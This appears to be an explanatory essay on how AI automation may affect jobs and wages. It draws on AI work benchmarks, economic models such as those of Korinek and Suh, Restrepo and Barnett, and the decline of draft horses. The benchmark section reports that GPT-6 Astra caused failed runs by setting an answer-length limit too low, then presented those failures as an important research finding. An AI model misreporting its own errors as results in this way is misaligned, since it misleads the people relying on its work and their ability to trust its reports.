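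They also looked for these patterns in practice, combining ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for and descriptions of the order of steps in business processes and occupations. AI did runs of neighbouring steps far more often than chance would produce. It was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the steps beside it, and workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered used less AI. These are correlations. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

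The model's assumptions favour AI. Failed attempts waste only the time spent checking them, and the checker always recognises a bad result. The list of steps is also fixed, so no new tasks can appear. Because a person still checks every run, the worker in the example keeps the job and gets through more than twice as much work. Total employment then depends on how much more of the product customers buy.

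In the model, replacement can come in jumps. Better AI may change little for a while because the cheapest way to divide the work stays the same. Then a small further improvement makes it worthwhile to give AI a longer run of steps, and it takes over several at once. Corn farmers went through something similar when the Fordson saved them about one horse and the later Farmall could replace the whole team.

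### How wide AI's range was in late 2026

Researchers have begun to test on real work whether AI can do a whole job, including the awkward parts. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers marked the results against the standard that Epoch expects of employees, where 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

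The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style, but still drew a cluttered chart where the staff designer drew a simple one. But Epoch had to drop the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Epoch has since partly automated that step.

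In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. After the October round, Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a human had submitted it, though such drafts can still help someone who can find and fix the mistakes. For now, Epoch's staff are still needed to check and correct the AI's work, as the farmer was still needed to drive the tractor. The test covers one small research organisation, whose work suits AI unusually well.

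The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid Upwork freelancers to do, in fields from architecture to audio, and the median project took 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human experts judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared, the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The best score was 15.8 per cent by July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November, according to the analyst Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

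In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI was no less successful on index projects that took humans longer. It could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear or trying out a real-time game. For most freelancers, then, the time a project took them was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

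Reliability also affects cost, as in Demirer and colleagues' formula. The July test allowed up to $150 of computing per project for the best model. A client who spent that much on every project would have paid about $950 for each acceptable result at a 15.8 per cent pass rate, compared with an average of $633 for a human freelancer. At a 41.3 per cent pass rate, the client would have paid about $360. The failures are also hard to spot without skilled people. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom pictures came from an image generator and had little to do with the 3D model the client had ordered, which a judge could discover only by opening the file. This supports Tabarrok's hope that people can move up to directing and checking, at least while AI remains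 a poor judge of its own work.

On this evidence, AI is still far from replacing people across the whole range of their work, but it is quickly closing the gap on computer work. Manufacturers needed about twenty years to get from a tractor that could plough to one that could do nearly everything a team of horses did. The index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about one year. Progress may slow, since the remaining projects are presumably the hardest. Mollick (2026), who teaches management and writes about AI at work, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest Claude model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, and that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

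### Work that needs a body

The freelance index leaves out the same things. It excludes projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge, so it doesn't cover most of the work done by a cleaner, a nurse or a site foreman.

Evidence on AI's physical abilities is thinner. Hinchcliffe reports a test by Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 controlled a pair of simulated robot arms and succeeded at 64.9 per cent of the tasks, against 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It is notable that a general language model can do this at all, but real kitchens and building sites have wet floors, hidden pipes and frail people, and a system that failed about a third of the time would be useless there. Driverless cars already carry passengers in some cities, which shows that machines can cope with a messy environment once engineers have spent many years on a single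 job.

Tabarrok would worry most about wages if robotics advanced quickly while AI's intelligence stalled, because robots would then match people at physical work without bringing much growth. There is little sign of such a stall in 2026. If both advance together, automation of physical work would still be delayed by the need to build every robot, whereas a company can copy a model as often as its chips allow. American farmers took decades to switch from horses after general-purpose tractors went on sale. Cheap robots might spread faster, but plumbers and care workers would probably have years of warning that translators did not get.

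## What do economic models say happens to wages?

Economists have built several models of what happens to wages as machines take over one kind of work after another. The results range from wages that rise for ever to wages too low to live on. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much work machines remain unable to do and what besides labour is scarce.

### A town with two tasks

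Suppose a town's only business is home-delivered meals. Each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery, and the ingredients cost nothing. Customers will pay $40 a meal, and at that price they want more meals than the town's workers can make and deliver. Employers compete for workers until the wage reaches $20 an hour, at which point the two hours of labor cost the full $40.

Then someone invents a machine that can cook but not deliver. If it costs $10 an hour, a meal now takes one machine hour and one human hour, and competition for drivers pushes the wage up to $30. If the machine gets cheaper, the savings go to the workers, because their hours are scarce.

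Finally, a better machine can deliver too, and anyone can buy as many as they like. Companies can now serve everyone who wants a meal, so competition pushes the price down to the cost of two machine hours. No company will pay a person more per hour than a machine costs for the same work.

| What machines can do | Cost of a machine hour | Price of a meal | Hourly wage | Meals an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
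| Nothing | – | $40 | $20 | 0.5 |
| Cook | $10 | $40 | $30 | 0.75 |
| Cook | $4 | $40 | $36 | 0.9 |
| Cook and deliver | $4 | $8 | $4 | 0.5 |
| Cook and deliver | $1 | $2 | $1 | 0.5 |

The wage rises to $36 if a $4 machine can only cook, but falls to $4 if the machine can do both jobs. In the second case, a worker who buys only meals can still buy half a meal with an hour's wage, as before the machines, however cheap the machines become. A worker who also pays rent may be much worse off.

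This result depends on the town being able to buy more machines. If it had only a few and couldn't get more, it would still be short of meals. The price would stay at $40, a machine's owner could charge $20 an hour for it, and a person would also earn $20 an hour.

### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a whole economy this way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks, so teaching a class includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks lost. They rank the tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, although people find it easy.

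In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation index is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do at a given time. It grows exponentially, like the power of computer chips. New jobs do not help people escape automation, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before. Workers therefore lose the protection they had in Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier models, where they could always move into new tasks.

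The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one adds little without more of the others. In tasks that machines can do, one unit of machinery does as much as one unit of labour. Labour is therefore scarce as long as there are fewer workers per task that only people can do than machines per task that machines can do.

Suppose an economy has ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. When machines can do half the tasks, each human task gets a tenth as much labour as each machine task gets machinery. When machines can do 90 per cent, the machinery is spread over nine times as many tasks as the labour, so the amounts per task are almost equal. They become equal at ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point, some people do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of machinery earns. With equal amounts of machinery and labour, the threshold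 would be 50 per cent.

The next table is calculated from Korinek and Suh's formulas with ten units of machinery and their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. The wage and output are both 1 when machines can't do any tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
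| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage first rises and then falls as machines take over more tasks. Using plentiful machinery for another task raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds the displaced workers into those remaining tasks, which lowers the wage. The crowding gets worse as automation spreads, because raising the automated share from 50 to 60 per cent removes a fifth of the human tasks, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent removes half. In this example the wage peaks when machines can do 70 per cent of tasks, and has fallen by three-quarters from that peak when they can do 90 per cent.

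If it is harder to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, the wage rises for longer and then falls more steeply. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that the wage rises until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drops by about 85 per cent over the next few percentage points of automation.

### The race with investment

The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed, but automation makes machinery more profitable, so people would build more of it. The added machinery raises wages by making labour scarce again. In Korinek and Suh's model, the path of wages depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

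In Korinek and Suh's illustrative example, wages grow by 2 per cent a year if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a peak of 18 per cent a year, when the share shrinks by 9 per cent a year. Beyond that, investment cannot keep up and wage growth slows. If the share shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, wages fall to what machinery earns and stop growing. The growth rates are so high because Korinek and Suh assume that machinery able to do everything would produce half its own value every year, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

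They simulate four futures.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A little more each year, but never everything | Rise by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A great deal very soon, but some tasks always remain | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

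These futures differ in whether they assume the complexity of human work has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh suggest that it does, because the brain can do only so much computing. In that case, wages collapse once machines pass the limit, however much people save and invest. The dates are much less well supported than the logic, because they come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

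A shortage of suitable chips could also change when wages fall. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that lets AI do many new tasks before anyone has built the computers to run it. Wages don't change at first, then fall as the computers arrive and replace people. Once everyone has left those tasks, further investment raises wages again, provided there is other work for people to do.

If people differ in the hardest task they can do, automation reaches some of them long before others. The pay of those it has reached falls to what machinery earns, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. People who have spent the most on training lose the most when automation reaches them, because it makes the skills that earned them a higher wage worthless.

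Korinek and Suh also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would have no reason to intervene for about 14 years. After that, wages would keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

### The horse's hump

Horses went through a similar rise and fall. Their numbers and prices rose while railways still relied on them for short trips, but the average price of an American horse almost halved between 1910 and 1924 as engines took over more of their work.

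The model also helps explain why horses began to lose value before machines could do all their work. Displaced horses crowded into the jobs that remained. Dealers shipped unwanted horses to the South, where horse prices halved while hardly any farms had a tractor, though the slump in farm prices accounts for some of that fall.

The comparison with horses fails in two ways. Korinek and Suh keep the number of workers fixed, so only wages can adjust, whereas breeders reduced the number of horses. The wage in their model also never falls below its level before automation, while by 1943 a North Carolina mule's work was worth less than a tenth of its upkeep. For wages to fall that far, something other than labor would have to be scarce.

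### The cost of the computing that could replace a worker

Pascual Restrepo developed the earlier models of new tasks with Acemoglu. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he drops the assumption that people keep an advantage in new tasks. He assumes instead that AI can do any kind of work, including therapy and nursing, with enough computing, and that the amount of computing grows without limit. He grants that a machine may lack the human touch, but supposes that enough extra computing could make up for it.

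Restrepo's model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay the same size without slowing growth. Restrepo proves that, in the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to justify the computing power.

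Once AI can do all the bottlenecks, people and computers no longer multiply each other's output. Their contributions simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = P × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing that it would take to replace every worker, and P is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns P times the computing needed to replace them at the hardest task they can do. If an hour of a nurse's hardest work would take $30 of computing, the nurse earns $30 an hour. Supplementary work that nobody automates pays less than that limit, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

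Wages therefore stop growing while output grows as fast as computing does. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers do about 10²¹. At the upper estimate, eight billion brains do eight million times as many operations as the computers. If computing caught up, people would earn half of all income, and if it then grew a hundredfold, they would earn about 1 per cent. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also predicts that labour's share of income will approach zero, but it takes no position on whether wages will rise.

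Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls close to zero. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before computers did any work. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, those workers would make as much as they did before. In a competitive market, no rearrangement of workers can raise total output, so they must already have been producing at least that much in the economy with AI. The town's workers, for example, never earned less than their original half a meal an hour.

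This result is comforting, but what it guarantees is limited. It covers total pay, so some workers can lose a great deal while others gain. The comparison is with an economy that has no computing, so wages can still fall far below a later peak. The result also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If the zone needed land or energy that AI companies also wanted, it would have to match the prices they paid, and its workers could end up poorer than before. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

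Horses did not meet this condition. A county that banned tractors could have kept ploughing as many acres per horse as before. But it would still have needed land to feed the horses, and it would have had to value that land at what cattle farmers and food buyers elsewhere would pay.

How abruptly wages would change depends on what holds AI back. If AI could already do a job but computing was scarce, people would leave the work gradually and pay would change smoothly. If computing was plentiful but AI still needed a discovery to do the job, some workers' pay would drop suddenly when the discovery came. The worst drop comes when AI learns the last task that a group of workers had to itself, as in the town example, where the wage fell from $36 to $4.

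### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), starts from the input that Restrepo's guarantee leaves out. Barnett's formula for output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, and each equals the share of income that goes to that input. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour, and wages equal the value of the extra output from one more worker.

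Suppose labour gets 60 per cent of income, capital 30 and land 10. If AI makes the workforce a hundred times larger and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, each worker has as many tools as before but only a hundredth of the land, and the wage falls by 37 per cent. If the workforce and capital both grow a millionfold, it falls by 75 per cent.

Barnett thinks the shortage of ordinary capital could come first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. But AI would also help build and invent things, and Barnett thinks faster invention could keep wages up for many years.

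Barnett expects invention to slow down in the long run, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention can no longer keep up with the growing number of AI workers, adding more of them lowers wages. Without AI, wages would stop falling at subsistence, because workers would starve and the survivors' labour would become scarcer. AI removes that floor, as tractors did for horses. Wages could then fall to the cost of the energy that runs the AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

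Epoch AI's essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Barnett presents these as guesses, and the formula cannot produce them because it doesn't include dates. In the formula, land also has only a weak effect on wages. If land's share of income is 10 per cent, technology only four times as productive would offset the effect on wages of a millionfold increase in workers and capital. The effect of land would be much stronger if it were so hard to replace that its share of income kept rising, which this kind of formula rules out.

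Korinek and Suh also model an economy with a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 per cent of income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, where machines never learn to do everything, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25. This is because the resource holds back investment, which can't keep up with automation. In a separate model where AI also does research, wages eventually grow rapidly with the rest of the economy, because better technology raises output, which pays for more research. They expect scarce resources to limit that growth in the end, but they did not model the two together.

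### Why cheap machines need not mean low pay

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a February 2025 post by the economist Philip Trammell, disputes the common argument that nobody will pay people a decent wage if a robot can do their job for the price of a little electricity. If a little electricity could do a day's work, it would be very valuable, and power companies could charge accordingly. So although the wage cannot exceed the cost of the machine, that cost can rise.

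Much then depends on returns to scale, or how much output grows when all inputs grow in proportion. If doubling the workers and the capital doubles output, adding robots is like adding people. As long as buildings and tools grow at the same rate, each worker, human or robot, produces as much as before, and wages need not fall. But if land or minerals run short, doubling workers and capital less than doubles output, and wages fall as the number of robots grows. Barnett describes this case. Trammell thinks this scarcity is a weak force at present, because natural resources earn a relatively small share of income.

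Under constant returns, more machines raise wages if people and machines are even slightly complementary. Trammell gives an exception in which some capital helps people work and some produces goods without them. As the second kind becomes more productive, investors move their money into it, and people are left with fewer tools. In a version of this example where labour and the capital that helps it each get half the income from their joint output, the wage halves every time the second kind doubles in productivity. This can happen even when land is not scarce. A wagon driver would lose in the same way if lenders stopped paying for new wagons because trucks earned more.

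Trammell also objects to the wage level in Korinek and Suh. They fitted their formula to today's economy, then made machines perfect substitutes for people while keeping one of the formula's other settings fixed. There was no particular reason to fix that setting rather than another, and a different choice could have put the final wage almost anywhere. Wages in the model would still rise and then fall, but "collapse" describes the fall from the peak and doesn't reliably indicate how poor workers would be afterwards.

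In their survey of this research, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automated production would greatly increase growth and reduce labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and which kinds of technology improve fastest.

### Losing jobs instead of pay

In all these models, wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, instead model a labour market where finding a job takes time and AI can leave people without one. They predict that AI will eliminate 23 per cent of jobs, with about half of that loss in the first five years.

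In their model AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work, and it also deteriorates as errors appear. Its capability grows at a yearly rate of

learning rate × share of people in work − error rate.

In Wang and Wong's model, employers replace people with AI more often as it gets better. That leaves AI with fewer people to learn from, so it improves more slowly. It stops improving when the share of people in work has fallen from 95 per cent to 73 per cent, which is the error rate (0.462 a year) divided by the learning rate (0.632 a year). The share of jobs that AI could take over affects how quickly this happens but not the final share of people in work. Output per worker rises by 366 per cent, and those who still have jobs earn more.

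The headline figure depends on those two rates, and neither measures the quantity it stands for in the model. The error rate comes from Moore's law, by assuming that AI loses half its capability every 18 months. The learning rate comes from a setting in machine-learning software that controls how far a program adjusts itself at each step of training. Wang and Wong multiply this setting by the hours that people spend working with AI, but it does not measure how much an AI system learns from an hour in an office. The setting is usually about 0.001, though they note that it ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01. At 0.002, their formula would leave 37 per cent of people in work. At 0.0005, AI would deteriorate faster than it learned and would never become established.

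The idea that AI needs employed people to improve is also doubtful. Epoch AI's tests with a board game found little sign that AI models learn from experience, and developers can train a model in one place and copy it everywhere. If AI could improve without workers, nothing in this economic model would stop job losses at 23 per cent.

Other plausible settings produce job gains instead of losses. If employers have nearly all the power in wage bargaining and replacing a worker with AI costs more than about 30 per cent of what the job produces, the economy can settle into a state where AI keeps improving and employment rises slightly. Employers then use the threat of replacement to hold down pay, and workers get a smaller share of a much larger output. Wang and Wong estimate the actual cost at 0.43 per cent, based on what American companies spend on generative AI relative to their sales. That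 is probably far too low, because companies were not yet replacing many workers with AI.

### When a lower wage buys more

Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, measure wages in units of a single all-purpose good, so a wage collapse in their models means that wages buy less. But a model with one good cannot show software getting cheaper while rent goes up.

Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and spends $120 of it on things that AI can make cheaper, such as clothes, software and legal advice. The other $80 goes on rent, energy and food. The table shows what the same purchases would cost after automation.

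| New daily wage | The cheaper things | Rent, energy and food | Total | Can the worker still buy it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12 | $80 | $92 | Yes, with $8 left over |
| $100 | $60 | $80 | $140 | No |
| $100 | $12 | $110 | $122 | No |
| $70 | Free | $80 | $80 | No |

A worker whose money wage has halved is better off in the first row, because prices have fallen even further, but not in the second, where prices have fallen too little to make up for the pay cut. In the last two rows, rent, energy and food alone cost more than a day's pay, in one case because their prices have risen and in the other because the wage has fallen so far. The worker has to cut back on them even if everything else is free.

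Rent, energy and food prices are the most likely to stay high. AI could make houses much cheaper to design and build, but it could not add land in a crowded city. The history of horse feed is only partly reassuring, because tractors freed land, while AI needs land and energy and could raise their prices. Epoch AI's essay describes a hypothetical distant future in which computers take up so much land that people cannot earn enough to buy food.

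Cheap necessities also help people in a way they never helped horses. If food and housing became almost free, a worker could live on a very low wage and still find an employer willing to pay it, because the employer pays only the wage. Even free feed would not have saved the North Carolina mule, because its owner also paid for the extra human time it required. People may also have income from sources other than work, which is why Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to rise even as wages collapse.

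If rent, energy and food keep their old prices, someone who lives on wages alone can lose only the share of their pay that they spend on other things before they have to cut back on these three, however cheap those other things become. That share is 60 per cent for the worker in the table and 30 per cent for a poorer worker who spends 70 per cent of their pay on rent, energy and food.

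## Will people keep paying for work done by people?

Most models in which wages collapse assume that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. If buyers prefer a person, some jobs could stay with people however cheap machines become. Horses are a partial precedent, since Americans still keep millions of them for pleasure.

### The horses people kept

The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* (2023) gives the latest national estimate, 6.65 million horses. The Council is a trade association and projects the number from surveys of households and owners. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counts far fewer animals, 2.4 million horses and ponies and about 260,000 mules, burros and donkeys, but it covers only farms and so misses many animals at riding and boarding stables.

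Farms had 25.2 million horses and mules in 1920, according to USDA's *Changes in the U.S. Equine Industry, 1998−2015* (2017), and Olmstead and Rhode put the number elsewhere at 2.1 million. The Council's estimate of today's population is 24 per cent of that total, and the farm count is 10 per cent. Some of today's animals still work. In 2015, about a quarter of American operations with five or more animals used them mainly for farm or ranch work. So even on the higher estimate, people's liking for horses themselves sustains roughly a fifth of the old population. The human population has also tripled, so the ratio has fallen from one horse for every four Americans in 1920 to one for every fifty now.

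This demand did not rescue the draft animals. The number of horses and ponies on farms fell to 1.6 million in 1974, then rose to 4 million by 2007. But buyers also wanted different animals. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The number of mules on farms fell from 5.7 million in 1925 to 66,000 in 1969. Mules could not become racehorses. People are more adaptable, but a bookkeeper who loses her job may still be unable to find paid work as a singer.

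Pleasure horses also depend on their owners' incomes. A third of the horse owners in the Maryland study had household incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 19 per cent of households in the census. Across eleven American breeds, registrations of new foals fell from 277,000 in 2001 to 105,000 in 2019, and had recovered only to 124,000 by 2022. The Foundation links the drop to the 2008 recession.

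### Wants that only people can satisfy

Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the desire for human company the strongest reason to think human labour will not disappear soon. They reject the argument, which Mabry and Sharplin also made, that unlimited human wants keep work safe. Growing demand for transport did not protect horses' work, because passengers didn't mind what pulled them. But people go to plays and matches to watch other people, regulars choose a bar partly for its welcome, and a therapist's bond with a client is part of the treatment. Even so, Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw "a real possibility" that there would be too little demand for human company to keep human labour as important as it had been.

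The economist Imas is more hopeful in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend more on what he calls "relational" goods, where the person providing them is part of what the customer is buying. He includes nursing, teaching, childcare, hospitality, craft work and live performance, and estimates that such sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

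Imas bases the argument partly on two sets of experiments about exclusivity. In the first, with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been paying to impress anyone. In the second, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been used to make them. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's price by 44 per cent if it was human-made, but by only 21 per cent if AI had generated it. Imas concludes that people see anything made by AI as easy to copy, however few copies exist.

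If both prints would sell for $100 in a large edition, a single copy of the human's would sell for $144 and a single copy of the AI's for $121, so the human artist would earn 19 per cent more than the AI's owner. Even so, an artist who needed a day for a print would struggle against a machine that needed a minute. Buyers pay this premium for having something that others cannot have, so it helps a portrait painter more than a musician whose recordings anyone can stream. An hour of a nurse's attention is exclusive too. But the experiments used art prints and other products, and Imas's extension of the results to nurses and teachers is an untested guess.

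### When buyers know who made it

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested more directly whether people will pay extra for human work. In the first of three studies, 296 people each designed three simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They could play each version and ask for changes three times. Then they bid real money to play somebody else's game for about a minute instead of the plain game it started from. Other games in the market came from an AI model that had instructed the same coding agent only once, with no chance to try the result.

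Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. In the later studies, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, made better games than the amateurs, but a separate group of buyers still offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative. Before seeing the AI's idea, however, amateurs had predicted that their own game would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

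Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and told others nothing. Buyers who didn't know paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew paid 6.0 cents more. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. The study could have missed a preference for human designers worth a few cents, but not a large one. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer made no difference to what buyers paid.

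Two other experiments suggest that thinking more highly of human work doesn't always lead people to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those readers thought less of the story, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it as the others were. A summary of research on art from Columbia Business School reports that a human-made label led people to value a work more only when they saw it beside work labelled as AI-generated.

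People can buy all of these products without meeting the maker. Nobody in the game experiment met a designer, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers who are familiar with the makers might develop a preference that a label does not produce. The evidence is discouraging for illustrators, game designers and writers of short fiction who hope that a "made by humans" label will protect their pay. We can infer much less from it about childcare or hairdressing, where the customer spends the whole time with the worker.

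### Every dollar has to land somewhere

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) argues that human labour could survive even if most preferences for work done by people turned out to be weak. He uses Leontief's own method of tracing a purchase back through its suppliers. The price of a cup of coffee pays the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and the people who built the lorry. Demand for labour across the economy depends on how much people spend, which products they buy, and how much human work goes into each product at every stage. It would disappear only if none of that spending paid for human work.

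Albrecht asks what customers will buy with the money they save when AI makes things cheaper. In the past, they spent such savings on services, which pay a larger fraction of their income to workers. Most American consumer spending went on goods in 1929, and about two-thirds goes on services today. He writes that spending did not shift in the same way toward work done by horses.

Albrecht takes "humans become horses" to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. Horses themselves don't meet that definition, because a small demand for them remained in racing and recreation. People could lose most of their income from work long before demand for their labour reached zero.

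Albrecht calculates how far above zero labour's share of income would stay. He supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy completely, that the other 15 per cent of spending goes on things like elder care, surgery, skilled trades and live performance, and that at least 30 per cent of that spending pays for human work. Labour then earns at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent of all income. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but he assumed both numbers, and lower ones would give a lower bound.

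He also points out that 4.5 per cent of a much larger economy might be a lot of money. Albrecht's figures for labour's share today range from 55 to 67 per cent across different groups of American industries. At those shares, total income would have to reach 12 to 15 times its present level for workers together to earn as much as they do now. The table takes today's share as 60 per cent and shows the results under other assumptions.

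| Share of spending on work that still involves people | Part of that spending that pays workers | Labour share | Growth in total income needed to match today's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 3.3 times |
| 15% | 60% | 9% | 6.7 times |
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 13 times |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 40 times |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 120 times |

With Albrecht's numbers, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would need 88 years to make up the loss. If the labour share fell to 4.5 per cent within 20 years, income would have to grow by almost 14 per cent a year over that time to keep total pay from falling. At 3 per cent growth, total pay would drop to about a seventh of today's level.

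Matching today's total pay would not protect most workers either. A few famous performers could earn much of it, a possibility Philip Trammell raises in his essay for Forethought. The calculation also assumes that the people who receive the other 95.5 per cent of income, mainly property owners, will want to spend some of it on other people's work.

### Is human work a luxury?

Imas and Albrecht both respond to Trammell's essay, which came out in March 2026, before theirs. He begins with a stronger version of their case than they give. He shows that even a mild preference for human work could make it a luxury, which in economics means something people spend a larger fraction of their income on as they get richer. Such a preference could eventually direct nearly all spending to human work.

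His example measures a person's satisfaction as

10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so this person could live happily without human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. In a competitive market, prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit adds, so machine-made goods become almost worthless once there are plenty of them. The table, calculated from this formula, keeps human services at one unit.

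| Machine-made goods | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9% |
| 2 units | 12% |
| 5 units | 52% |
| 10 units | 99% |

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run, partly because labour would not be the only scarce thing. Beaches, minerals, historical objects and patented products will stay scarce too, as will the means to beat a rival in war or in court, since an army's value depends largely on whether it is better than the enemy's. American mining already accounts for 1.2 per cent of national income, while wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 per cent.

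Demand for human work also depends on how people want to spend their time. A concert takes an evening as well as the price of a ticket. If a human concert would give somebody $40 worth of pleasure, and staying at home with some future AI entertainment would give them $60 worth, they would not go to the concert even if it were free. Trammell compares this to a free taxi service with horses, which most passengers would refuse once the novelty had worn off, because it would be slow and bumpy. People who like horses may still go riding at the weekend, but their free time is limited.

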